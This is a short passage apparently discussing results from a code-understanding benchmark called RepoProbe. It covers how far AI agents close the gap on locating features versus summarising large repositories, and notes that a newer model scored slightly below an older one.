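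Current agents therefore narrow the gap for questions that a search or a test run can answer, such as where a feature is implemented or what a function returns. It is less clear whether they narrow it for summaries, because running a program shows what it does for the chosen inputs but not which of 1,200 files belong in the overview. The models in RepoProbe are some months behind the strongest ones available in December 2026, so a new test might give higher scores. But GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than GPT-5.2, so newer models do not necessarily explain code better.
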